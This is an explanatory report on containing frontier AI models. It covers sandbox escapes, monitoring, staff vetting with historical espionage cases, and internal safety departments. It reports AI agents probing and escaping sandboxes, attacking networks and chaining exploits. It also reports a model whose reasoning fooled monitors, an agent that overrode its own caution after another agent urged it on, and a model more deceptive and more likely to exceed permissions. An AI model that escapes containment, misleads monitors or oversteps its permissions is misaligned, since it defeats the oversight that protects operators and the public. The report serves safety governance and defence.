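chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − 6 ÷ 141,006)^10,000 ≈ 0.35

If the same developer then ran a million similar tasks, it should expect about 43 break-ins. But the cases were not random, since four of the six came from one exercise. A developer that left out that exercise would have missed most of them.

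Each new model makes earlier test results less useful. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model trained for very long tasks failed in ways that the company's existing tests had not covered. According to OpenAI, earlier models stopped when they reached the limits of a sandbox, but this one often kept looking for a way round them. Anthropic's tests before release did not show how badly Mythos 5 would behave. They had never included a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution.

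A developer can only attack its boundary with the models and people it already has, and the next model may be better at this than all of them. The developer can partly compensate by giving the attackers advantages that a model in training would lack, such as the network plans, the source code, a stolen administrator password and much more time. If they still fail, the boundary has some safety margin, though nobody knows how much. That margin can also disappear without any change in the model. OpenAI warns in its report that several unrelated changes, each harmless alone, can open a gap over a few days. A test result is therefore evidence about the network on the day of the test.

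### Useful output as a way out

Even if a model could never reach an outside machine, people would still take its work out of the building, because a model is of little use if nobody acts on its answers, code or designs. They can check this work only as far as they understand it. A sufficiently capable model could produce work whose harmful effects they would not recognise, and they would cause the harm themselves by acting on it.

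Suppose the model writes 100,000 lines of control software for a power grid. A reviewer who read 200 lines an hour would need 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work, and might still miss a flaw written to look like an ordinary mistake. The operator could release software that nobody fully understood, or withhold it and give up much of what the model was built to provide. The cap on outbound data would not stop the software from leaving, because the program is tiny compared with the model's weights.

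When Anthropic tested new monitors on the transcripts of its incidents, those that review a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning persuaded them that the environment was simulated. OpenAI's agents also swayed one another. One had written that it should not harm real infrastructure, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. None of these models was a superintelligence, and Anthropic found no sign that its models were trying to evade oversight. People may be harder to persuade than a monitoring program, but they read far less of what a model writes.

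The severity of the problem depends on what the model produces. A simple, trusted program can check a formal mathematical proof line by line, however clever or dishonest its author. Tests inside the facility can catch many software faults, but not those that appear only under conditions the testers never tried. The only way to check advice on a military plan or a company's strategy may be to follow it and see what happens. An operator could release proofs freely, release code only when engineers understand it, and refuse to take strategic advice from the model at all. That would be much safer than releasing everything, so containment can still be worthwhile, but the operator would give up a lot of what people want such a model for.

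### The computability argument

Manuel Alfonseca, Manuel Cebrian and four colleagues gave the pessimistic view a mathematical form in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021). They consider a program that could examine any other program, together with its input, and always report correctly whether running it would harm people. They prove that no such checker can exist. The proof relies on a famous result of Alan Turing's from 1936, that no program can decide in every case whether another program will eventually finish or run for ever. It works like this:

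1. Assume that the perfect harm checker exists.
2. Take any program T and input I whose calculations harm nobody. Write a new program that runs T on I and, if T ever finishes, does something harmful.
3. The new program causes harm exactly when T finishes.
4. The checker's verdict on the new program would therefore reveal whether T finishes, whatever T and I were. Turing proved that no program can do this, so the checker cannot exist.

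The proof is sound, but it has less bearing on a real facility than the paper's title suggests. It rules out a checker that is right about every possible program, but not a cautious one that approves only what it can prove safe and rejects everything else, including many harmless programs. Engineers may also be able to prove that one particular program is safe. Real computers have finite memory, and an operator usually wants to know what will happen in the next hour or month, not for all time. Turing's problem can be solved in principle under those limits, although the calculation would often take far too long.

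The proof also doesn't depend on the model's intelligence. It applies to any computer that can run arbitrary programs, and people use such computers every day without a perfect harm checker. It limits our ability to predict what a program will do, but leaving out the network cable keeps a program off the internet even if nobody can predict what it would do there. The proof does limit the filter at the exit, because no automatic filter can let through every safe program and block every harmful one. Any filter will sometimes be wrong or have to refuse useful work.

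### Whether anyone has tried strong containment

Thiergart based her own pessimistic conclusion about superintelligence on security practice, not on computability. In the same May 2025 talk, she mentioned that someone had just used OpenAI's o3 model to find an unknown flaw in Linux, the operating system most servers run. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's agents were finding several such flaws and combining them without human direction. If models keep improving at that pace, a boundary that no current model can cross may not hold for long.

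The opposite reading of the 2026 escapes is that developers skipped basic precautions. Anthropic's models got out through an open connection, and the company believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the isolation had been in place as intended. Someone could have checked the isolation before each test by trying to load a public web page from inside the sandbox, which takes seconds. At OpenAI, the package store had its own internet connection, the monitors were off, and staff who saw the agents attacking the network let the test continue. These cases show that weak containment fails against current models, but they are poor evidence about air-gapped sites with monitors running, because none of the models was held in one.

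The second reading fits the facts better, with one reservation. The virtual machine escapes and hardware channels that OpenAI's agents found in the autumn did not result from lapses in basic care, and a more diligent team might have missed them too. For such flaws, Thiergart advises making the system radically simpler, because every extra component gives an attacker something else to try. An operator who removes the package store's internet link, or the store itself, no longer depends on the store's software being free of flaws.

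Both sides can agree that containment gives a developer time, and Anthropic's later tests give some idea of how to use it. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic doubts how well these results carry over to the real world, and 30 per cent is still far too high for a model that could reach anything important. But the rate fell within months, and Anthropic found some evidence that additional alignment training helped. A developer that used those months mainly to make its next model more capable could lose the benefit, because that model would be harder to contain with the same safeguards.

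## Choosing, vetting and watching the staff

The people who maintain a facility's boundary can also open it, even without meaning any harm. A technician can plug in a cable, a researcher can carry a drive out, and a tired engineer can let a test keep running after an alarm, as OpenAI's on-call staff did in June 2026. The US government's definition of insider risk, quoted in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026), covers people who do damage "wittingly or unwittingly". The operator therefore wants staff who are careful as well as loyal, and has to decide how many of them to trust with the weights.

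### Five staff levels

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues gives every job at the company one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on how close the job brings someone to protected models and the systems that guard them. SenL-1 is for ordinary corporate access, and SenL-5 is for custodians of the weights. The draft leaves the exact boundaries of the middle levels to a companion document. Outside developers who work on the company's hardware also receive levels.

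Everyone fills in a disclosure packet modelled on the SF-86, the form that applicants for American security clearances complete. The SF-86 asks about relatives and contacts abroad, debts, drug use and criminal record, among other things. A company can check the answers only against sources that a private employer may legally use.

| Level | Checks before access | Obligations that the level adds |
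|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Disclosure packet | Confidentiality agreement; acceptance of monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Disclosure packet | Reporting foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Disclosure packet, plus interviews with the person and their referees | Giving notice of travel; accepting two-person approval |
| SenL-5 | The same as SenL-4 | Special rules for custodians; restrictions after leaving the company |

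The company repeats the screening every 18 months at the bottom level and every 13 months at the top. It also rescreens anyone who moves to a more sensitive job or whose behaviour raises a concern. The levels differ much more in monitoring than in the timing of screening. At the lower levels the company checks criminal records from time to time and audits accounts, while at SenL-5 it closely watches what custodians do on the most restricted systems.

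The two-person rule requires two authorised people to be present in a Red Zone at all times. Only SenL-5 staff may enter one without an escort. The rule also requires two people to approve sensitive operations on the weights, and at least one of them must be a custodian. The company can enforce the approval requirement by splitting a cryptographic key between the two people, so that neither half works alone.

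Requiring a second person's approval should stop one person from quietly copying the weights, but it can't stop two people who have agreed to steal them. It also does little if the second person approves everything without looking. An operator can check for this by occasionally submitting a request that any attentive colleague would refuse.

### How many people can have access

A simple calculation shows why the number of people matters so much. Suppose that each person with access has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a hostile insider. This rate is invented, and nobody knows the real one, because successful spies do not appear in the statistics. If the company has given access to n people, each with a chance p of being hostile, and their loyalties are independent, then:

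chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

chance of at least two = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

| People with access | At least one hostile insider | At least two |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 26% |
| 2,000 | 86% | 59% |

The middle column gives the chance of at least one hostile insider, who could succeed alone if there were no two-person rule. With the rule, a theft requires at least two, and the last column gives the chance of that. The rule cuts the danger by a factor of about 40 for a group of 50 people, but a group of 2,000 is still more likely than not to include at least two hostile insiders. If better vetting halved the rate of hostile insiders, the chance of at least one among 2,000 people would fall only from 86 to 63 per cent, the same as if the company had halved the number of people.

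The SL5 draft makes it hard to keep the number of custodians at 50. Every terminal on the protected network has to be in a Red Zone, so a researcher below SenL-5 needs a custodian as an escort to work at a desk. With 50 custodians and 1,950 other staff on the network, each custodian would have to escort 39 people. The company would then be under pressure to promote hundreds of researchers to SenL-5, which would remove most of the benefit of having few custodians. A better arrangement would separate the right to enter a research office from the right to handle weights. Researchers could then work in pairs in the office without being promoted to custodian.

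### When insiders know each other

The figure of 0.1 per cent depends on the weakest assumption in the calculation, that whether one employee is hostile is independent of whether another is. An intelligence service with one agent inside will want a second, and the agent can recommend a friend for a job or point out a colleague with debts who might be recruited. If a lone hostile insider had a 1 in 10 chance of bringing in an accomplice (another invented figure), the chance of at least two among 50 people would rise from about 0.1 to 0.6 per cent. A corrupt or careless vetting officer could do even more damage by admitting several agents.

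The government guidance that the draft builds on suggests rotating people's duties to make collusion harder. If the company paired its 50 custodians at random every working day, two accomplices would have only a 1 in 49 chance of working together on a given day, but they would almost certainly share at least one shift over a year of 250 working days. Rotation would therefore hinder a theft that needed the same two people for weeks, such as a slow leak under the outbound cap, but would do little to prevent one that took an hour.

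Ordinary misconduct spreads between colleagues too. In 2014 the US Air Force found that dozens of nuclear missile officers at one base in Montana had cheated on proficiency tests or known about the cheating and kept quiet. All of them had passed a reliability screening and worked in crews of two. The case shows how a group can come to tolerate something that each member has a duty to report.

Software could replace the second person, but two copies of one model would be poor checks on each other. They have the same weights, so an argument that misled one would probably mislead the other. A company that let a model approve access to its own weights would also be relying on the system it was trying to contain.

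### Bringing the researchers to the data centre

A figure of 2,000 people is plausible, given that thousands of researchers work on OpenAI's training environments. Steven Adler expects that an air gap would force them to move to the data centre, and Infocom reports that he gave Fortune the example of Iowa. Few people who chose a career in San Francisco would welcome such a move.

The SL5 draft would let researchers work in an isolated office in the city instead of moving. They could keep their houses, but they still couldn't work from home or carry a phone at their desks. This arrangement depends on encrypted links to the data centre, and Thiergart and colleagues have not settled whether long-distance connections can withstand a hostile state. If those connections can't, Adler's description is roughly right.

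Companies have already taken some steps in this direction. McKay, in *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*, cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI used fingerprint scanners at its offices, kept proprietary technology on offline computers, and limited which employees could see sensitive algorithms or discuss them in shared spaces. These measures are useful, but they are far less demanding for staff than relocation would be.

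During the Manhattan Project, the army housed scientists and their families on a remote mesa at Los Alamos, New Mexico, guarded the gates and censored the post. Living on site makes it harder for a foreign agent to meet staff by chance, and sudden wealth or strange visitors are more noticeable in a small town. It does much less to stop people who were already spies when they arrived. Wartime scientists also expected to go home within a few years, whereas an AI company might need its staff indefinitely. Shifts of a few weeks, as on an oil platform, might be easier to recruit for, though every departure would give staff a chance to smuggle something out.

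### Klaus Fuchs at Los Alamos

Fuchs was a German physicist and Communist who fled to Britain in 1933. The German consulate reported his Communism to the British authorities in 1934, but they considered him a minor risk and let him join their atomic bomb work in 1941. He offered his services to Soviet intelligence that year. When he went to the United States with a British team in late 1943, the Americans relied on Britain's assurance that he was safe.

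Klaus Fuchs reached Los Alamos in 1944. The following year he gave a courier in nearby Santa Fe a description of the plutonium bomb. No guard or censor caught him. In 1949, American codebreakers reading old Soviet cables found evidence that led to him, and he confessed in January 1950. A British court sentenced him to 14 years in prison.

A longer questionnaire would probably not have stopped Fuchs, because officials already had the most important fact about him. They discounted it partly because it came from the Nazi government and partly because Britain badly needed physicists. An AI company competing for a few hundred exceptional researchers would be similarly tempted to discount warnings. The person who needs the vacancy filled should therefore not decide on clearance.

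At least three other people at Los Alamos were passing secrets to the Soviet Union: the physicist Theodore Hall, the machinist David Greenglass and the engineer Oscar Seborer. The historians Harvey Klehr and John Earl Haynes publicly identified Seborer only in 2019. Four known spies in a workforce of a few thousand is close to the invented rate of 1 in 1,000, but one wartime laboratory is weak evidence for a general rate.

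The two-person rule would have made little difference either, because Fuchs was authorized to know what he gave away and could write it down from memory, as an AI researcher could with a training method. Compartments limit how much any one person knows, and restrictions after employment may delay the use of that knowledge, but former employees will still remember what they learned.

### Linwei Ding at Google

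Ding's case shows how an insider can get past a technology company's controls. He joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. From May 2022 he copied confidential material about Google's AI chips and data centres into a notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. This method helped him avoid immediate detection. During this time he became involved with two technology companies in China, one of which he founded.

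Google noticed an upload by Ding in December 2023. He told an investigator that he had only wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement saying he had deleted the files. The company learned only after he resigned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a start-up. It then searched his earlier activity and found the other uploads. It also discovered from security cameras that a colleague had used Ding's badge at the office to make it look as if he was there when he was in China.

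In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The conviction may deter others, but it came more than three and a half years after the first uploads and did not recover what he had taken.

Several measures in the SL5 draft address what Ding did. Staff at the higher levels must report foreign contacts, second jobs and travel, and Ding would have had to lie about all three. The mantraps make it much harder to use someone else's badge, and an air-gapped network has no route to a personal account. Screening when he was hired would probably have found nothing, because his known thefts began about three years later. Repeated checks would have a better chance of catching a theft like his, but they are 13 to 18 months apart, so most of it could still happen between checks.

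### What the nuclear reliability programme catches

The closest long-running precedent for repeated checks is the US military's Personnel Reliability Program, which began in the early 1960s and covers people who work with nuclear weapons. It requires continuing supervision as well as a security clearance. Commanders review medical and personal records, and colleagues are supposed to report anything that might make someone unreliable. The commander can suspend a person from nuclear duties temporarily, for example during an illness, or remove them altogether.

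Between 1975 and 1990, the military removed roughly 2.5 to 5 per cent of certified people each year. At those rates, a company with 50 custodians would lose one to three a year, and one with 2,000 would lose 50 to 100. Either company would need trained replacements. It would also have to find other work for the people it removed, because they would already know its secrets, and dismissing someone over a drinking problem, for example, could give that person a grievance.

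The programme usually removed people for drug or alcohol abuse, poor conduct or performance, or medical or psychological problems. It was evidently finding people who might be careless, impulsive or easy to blackmail. We can't tell from its figures how many disloyal people it missed, and a disciplined spy like Fuchs might have passed every review. A similar programme at a contained facility would mainly help prevent accidents and make it harder for outsiders to recruit staff.

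### What a private employer may ask

Employment law makes it harder for a company to copy such a programme. In California, where most of the leading American developers have their headquarters, state law requires an employer that pays an outside firm to investigate someone's character to disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written permission and let the person ask for a copy of the report. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites Senate testimony by Tom Lyons, of the counter-espionage group 2430, that these rules can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence. An applicant working for a foreign service could read the report and learn what the investigators had found.

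The rules also protect honest applicants from rumours and mistaken identity, so removing them altogether would be a serious loss. Just Security suggests that the government keep the sensitive intelligence and give the company only a recommendation about access. It also suggests that Congress override particular state procedures for a small set of AI jobs. The first idea would give companies information they could never gather themselves. But a rejected researcher would find it very hard to challenge a secret recommendation, so there should be some form of appeal.

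Thiergart and colleagues list staff monitoring in California and Illinois as an unsolved problem. Illinois, for example, requires written consent before a company collects fingerprints or face scans, which matters at a site with a biometric lock on every door. The vetting packets also need protection. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen the background investigation records of more than 21 million people, including many completed SF-86 forms. A company would hold far fewer records, but if stolen, they would give a foreign service a list of the debts, relatives and past troubles of everyone who can access the model weights.

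The US government may start helping AI companies vet their staff. In a June 2026 memorandum, the president told the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies, and listed personnel vetting among the possible kinds of assistance. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) also calls for vetting adapted to sensitive AI work. The paper drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society, though it does not list vetting among the ten most important areas.

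### Foreign-born researchers

The simplest rule, admitting only citizens, would be disastrous for an American developer. Just Security reports an estimate that about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. Of the researchers who published at leading AI conferences such as NeurIPS in 2024, 38 per cent took their first degree in China. Many who couldn't work at an American facility would work elsewhere, and China is actively recruiting them.

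A similar rule applied to Anthropic in June 2026, when the Commerce Department told the company that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. The company had no way to screen users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and shut out its own foreign employees. The department lifted the order on 30 June, but it could issue a similar one for another model.

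Even without such an order, US law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's country. Defence and chip companies have worked under this rule for decades, using written plans that limit who may see what. Just Security recommends that AI companies adopt similar plans and also record what staff ask an unreleased model and the model's outputs. Ordinary plans track who opened which file, but an unreleased model can produce controlled information that was never in a file.

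The proposed screening would focus more on conduct than nationality. Investigators would ask about regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with their officials and business interests there. Most staff would need only a basic check, while the few who could move weights or switch off a model's safeguards would face the most scrutiny. Screening for conduct makes more sense than a nationality test, which would have cleared the Manhattan Project spies Hall and Greenglass, both born in New York. It could still be unfair to researchers who visit their parents in China each year, and a company would need to distinguish ordinary family ties from those that could be used to pressure an employee.

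A company might still have to keep Chinese nationals out of tests that try to draw weapons information from a model, because the government's policy under the arms export rules is to refuse licences for them. Just Security would limit the exclusion to those tests. Thiergart and colleagues have not yet decided how to screen non-citizens and staff in foreign offices to an equivalent standard.

### Watching people who are supposed to speak up

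Monitoring software produces many false alarms when spies are rare. Suppose 2 of 2,000 staff are hostile, and a system flags 90 per cent of hostile people but also 5 per cent of innocent ones. It would flag about 102 people, of whom 100 would be innocent. If investigators treated every alert as a likely betrayal, staff would soon grow resentful, and the best researchers could easily move to a company that watched them less. An alert should lead to a discreet check before anyone loses access, unless the person could do serious damage immediately.

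The government guidance behind the SL5 draft recommends looking at personnel records too, because some insider crimes follow a long period of resentment or conflict with colleagues. But someone who repeatedly complains that a model is dangerous may leave the same kind of record. If the security team treats persistent objections as a warning sign, staff will learn not to raise them.

Many AI employees already have such objections. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* relays an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources. In it, employees at OpenAI and Anthropic worried about unreleased models and called their executives out of touch with the risks. Staff in a sealed, closely monitored building would find it much harder to speak to a journalist, so legal protection for people who report dangers becomes more important.

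The same problem arises with honest mistakes. A custodian who expects to lose their clearance for admitting that they propped open a door or misplaced a drive has good reason to say nothing, and the facility then loses its best chance of fixing the damage early. Operators could promise that no one will be fired solely for an accidental breach they report promptly. They could also send concerns about a model to people who have no access to vetting files and no say in clearances. If a site with thousands of staff goes for months without a single reported mistake, its managers should suspect that people are afraid to report them.

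## Setting up an internal safety department: duties, staff and power to stop

At a contained facility, the internal safety department decides whether work should stop when an employee reports a worrying model or a test gives an alarming result. It also judges whether the evidence is good enough for the company to start a training run, continue it, let staff use the model or send the weights elsewhere. The department doesn't guard the building or train the model.

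### Three lines of defence

Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, adapted for AI companies a scheme that is common in banking. It divides responsibility for risk among three groups, or lines. The first line is the people who build the product and their managers, who have to deal with the risks they create. The second line gives them expert help, but also monitors and challenges them. The third line is internal audit, a unit independent of management that checks the other two and reports to the board of directors. The teams at a contained facility would fit the scheme roughly like this:

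| Team | Job | Line |
|---|---|---|
| Training team | Builds the model and argues in writing that the run is safe | First |
| Alignment researchers | Try to make the model pursue what its operators intend | First |
| Security team | Protects the weights, the network and the building | First |
| Internal safety department | Tests the model, challenges the other teams' claims and can stop the run | Second |
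| Internal audit | Checks whether everyone else, including the safety department, is doing their job | Third |

If a company merged its safety department with its alignment researchers because they need similar skills, the merged team would have to judge whether its own methods had worked. Schuett advises against giving second-line duties to technical safety teams, which rarely see risk management as their job.

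The power to stop a run doesn't quite fit the scheme, because Schuett counts a company's lawyers as second line only if they advise and have no power to decide. A safety department that could only advise would be too weak for a facility like this. But one with a veto can misuse it or fail to use it, so internal audit has to check the department too.

Schuett's case for internal audit starts with the board's outside directors, who can replace the chief executive but work part-time and depend on what the executives tell them. They need an ally inside the company who doesn't answer to management. Outside auditors are a useful addition, but they lack context, see the company only at intervals and may not be allowed to see its secrets. Secrecy is a bigger obstacle for them at a sealed site, but internal auditors there can hold the same clearances as other staff.

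In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), Schuett warned that a company may care more about being seen to have an audit than about its substance. A useful audit would need to sample old alarms and check what the safety department did about each one. It would also have to happen often, because a company audited once a year could complete four 90-day training runs between audits. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) treats frequency as one of four main design choices, along with the audit's scope, the auditors' access to technical information and whether they come from inside or outside the company.

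Schuett found no high-quality studies of whether the three lines reduce risk, and the evidence for internal audit alone is thin. In one survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of other units, but risk may not have actually fallen. Critics point out that the second line may see only what the first line chooses to show it. The safety department should therefore take logs and checkpoints directly from the cluster rather than rely on the training team's summaries.

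Few developers have committed to anything like this. Of the 12 developers whose policies Stelling and colleagues scored, seven got zero for internal audit. The median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was also zero.

### What the department needs at each stage

| Stage | Information | Computing power | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the run | Training plan, results from earlier models, known holes in the boundary | Enough to repeat important tests on the previous model | Withhold approval |
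| During the run | Every checkpoint, live logs, the model's written reasoning | A reserved share of the cluster for tests and monitors | Pause at once, without asking anyone |
| Before staff use the model | Test results and a list of the tools and systems it will reach | Enough for long trial tasks, then for monitoring daily use | Refuse or restrict use, and withdraw it later |
| Before weights leave | Destination, who will hold them and how well they are protected | Enough to test the exact version that is leaving | Refuse to release its half of the export key |
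| After an incident | Original transcripts, the checkpoints involved, interviews with staff | Enough to replay the incident many times | Keep the work stopped until it understands the cause |

The department needs its own allocation of chips. Otherwise it would have to ask the training team for them, and that team would be under pressure to refuse whenever a training run was behind schedule.

### Before the run: a safety case and written stop conditions

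*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, as well as to release, and that safety cases are one way to do this. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties each safety case to the context in which a company deploys the system. An argument that holds for a model on an air-gapped cluster may fail once staff connect the same model to their email, so each stage needs a new or revised case.

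Stelling and colleagues describe three kinds of argument that developers typically use: that the model lacks dangerous abilities, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it had them, or that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. Before a run starts, the first and third are weak because the model doesn't exist yet. The training team can extrapolate from earlier models, but most of the case must depend on the safeguards.

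OpenAI endorsed a version of this approach on 28 September 2026. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that "structured safety documentation should be required" before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. OpenAI doubted that it could yet make full safety cases as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, so it asked for documentation now and called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a model inside or outside the company.

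The review procedure is the most promising part. According to 卜's article for a Chinese financial news site, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a second employee writes a "dissent report" on any holes in the safety case, with an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond. The case then goes to a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff, so that one level of management doesn't hold them all. This is sensible because senior executives face much the same commercial pressure.

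The safety case should include the conditions under which the run will stop. Stelling and colleagues borrow a useful form for these conditions from other dangerous industries. If a measure of risk passes a set value, a measure of protection must reach a set value too, and if it can't, the company pauses. For example, a company might decide to stop training if a checkpoint escapes from a copy of its sandbox in more than 1 of 100 attempts, and to resume only when engineers have closed every route it used.

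A company can agree on such numbers most easily before it has spent money on the run. After two months and hundreds of millions of dollars, managers will be tempted to interpret any vague condition in favor of continuing. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the policies it examined set conditions for halting development, but Stelling and colleagues found that most of the developers they scored use phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like a pause.

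### During the run: checkpoints and alarms

To test a checkpoint, the department loads a copy into a separate sandbox and tries to find out the worst the copy can do. It may first train the copy further in a dangerous skill, because a model can have an ability that ordinary questions don't bring out.

The department also has to decide how often to test. OpenAI's first safety policy, described in *OpenAI preparedness framework*, called for tests at least every time effective training compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) doubled. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's preparedness framework* supported frequent testing because a model's dangers might well change over a threefold increase in compute or less. One important ability, learning from examples in a prompt, had emerged fully over a fivefold increase.

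Testing only when compute doubles works badly within a single run. In a 90-day run at a steady pace, the last four tests would fall on days 11, 23, 45 and 90. The department would do no tests between day 45 and the end of the run, when the model is strongest. Evenly spaced tests avoid this gap.

The department could also test whenever the model improves by a set amount. In December 2026, InfoCom reported that OpenAI had proposed basing shared capability limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist conceded that the values are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A department that tests only its own company's models hardly needs to compare values between companies, but it could overlook a large jump in ability that came from such techniques.

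Alarms have to cover the time between tests. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, the safety, security and research teams then have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. Even if both time limits are met, up to an hour can pass between detection and a pause, and a fast model could do a lot of damage in that time.

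The September guidelines add an automatic pause if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. This protects against an absent or sleeping engineer, but not against a bad decision. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff saw an alert and let the test continue. A better default for serious alerts would be to pause first and require evidence to restart. A mistaken three-hour pause would lengthen a 90-day run by only about 0.14 per cent.

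Someone qualified has to be on duty day and night. Staffing one desk around the clock takes 168 hours a week, which is more than four full-time jobs. Allowing for holidays and training, that means five or six people. Investigating alerts takes more staff. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) cites about 1,000 moderately serious alerts in five months from OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents, or roughly seven a day. If each took four hours to investigate, that would occupy another five people full-time.

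The department also needs specialists in particular dangers. According to a spokesperson cited in TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), OpenAI has research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, who all report to its head of safety. The spokesperson disputed the article's headline.

### What testing costs

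Suppose a run needs 90 days of training and the company halts it six times, for three days each time, while the department tests a checkpoint:

added time = 6 × 3 days = 18 days

18 ÷ 90 = 20 per cent

The run now takes 108 days. Training could instead continue during the tests. This would save the 18 days, but by the time the department received each result, the model would have moved on from the tested version by 3 ÷ 90, or about 3 per cent of the run.

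| | Halt for each test | Train during each test |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the run | 108 days | 90 days |
| Training since the tested checkpoint | None | 3 days |
| Training to discard if one test fails | None | Up to 3 days |

If 1 test in 10 failed and the company went back to the tested checkpoint each time, it would discard an average of 1.8 days of training per run. That is a tenth of the time it would lose by halting for every test, so continuing to train during tests looks much more efficient.

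But going back to a checkpoint restores only the model. It doesn't undo anything the model did during those three days, such as copying a password or breaking into another server. The choice should depend on what the model can do while it trains. In pretraining, the long first stage, it only predicts text and has no tools, so the company can reasonably keep training during the tests. In reinforcement learning it often runs code and uses other software, so halting is worth the delay. If two of the six tests fell in that stage, halting only for those would add six days, or just under 7 per cent.

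OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the model activity it monitors, although this varies a lot between tasks. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release for two weeks. According to InfoCom, Anthropic delayed pretraining of new advanced models by six weeks, a decision it said had nothing to do with any security incident. The 18 days in the example are therefore within the range of delays that leading developers have already accepted.

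### Before staff use the model, and before its weights leave

Many of the risks of release begin when a company's own staff start using a model, because it then works with real code, real accounts and people who trust it. Company policies have been slow to reflect this. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covered internal use only "in some cases". By 18 November the company was stricter. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it moves to outside users. The company's Safety Advisory Group and a board committee "may" look at the results, so their involvement is apparently optional.

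The department should test the model with the same tools staff will give it, and could start by letting it read files but not change them. It also needs to retest the monitors because, as Carlucci and colleagues point out, a new model can replace an old one overnight while the monitors are still tuned to the old one's behavior. A newer model can also behave worse. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after tests found it more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to exceed its permissions.

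Sending weights out of the facility needs the strictest check, because the department can't pause a copy that someone else controls. Before approving a transfer, the department should confirm that the file is the version it tested by comparing a short digital fingerprint calculated from each copy. It should also inspect security at the destination, which might be a commercial data centre, a backup site or a government laboratory. If the department holds half of the cryptographic key that unlocks the export, nobody can skip these checks to meet a launch date.

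### After an incident

After an incident, the department's first job is to preserve the evidence. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's guidelines recommend storing agents' transcripts so that nobody can alter them, for example in write-once storage. The department can then replay the incident, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, to see what made the model misbehave.

The department also has to find out where else the model's outputs were used. Companies use models to write training data and to score other models' answers, so one misaligned model can affect its successors. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that OpenAI wants all such uses to be easy to trace, so that it can remove the effects if necessary. Without records of these uses, the department might have to recommend discarding every model that could have learned from the faulty one.

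California requires large developers to report safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat, according to Carlucci and colleagues. Developers decide much of the rest of their reporting policy, including what they treat as an incident internally. thezvi argues that an attempt should count even if a safeguard stopped it or the model gave up. The department should adopt this rule, because it can learn as much about the model's behaviour from a blocked escape as from a successful one, with much less harm.

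### Who can order a stop

Carlucci and colleagues used safety engineering methods to map who controls what in a typical AI company. They based this company on public documents, mainly the policies and reports of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, together with American and European law. For each task, they checked whether a named person or system was in charge and had a way to learn what was happening.

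They found plenty of detail about monitors, sandboxes and code review, but much less about the people above them. Four tasks had no named owner:

- deciding what the model may access as its role grows;
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and writing the quarterly summaries that California requires;
- pausing or restricting a model, or switching to a weaker one;
- reporting incidents to the regulator.

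They also found that an executive safety officer could let staff use a model temporarily before a full audit, but that nobody had the corresponding power to narrow its use. The imbalance may be smaller than they suggest because, according to their table, that officer also makes decisions that "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment. They acknowledge that a company may have someone responsible for each task without publishing their name.

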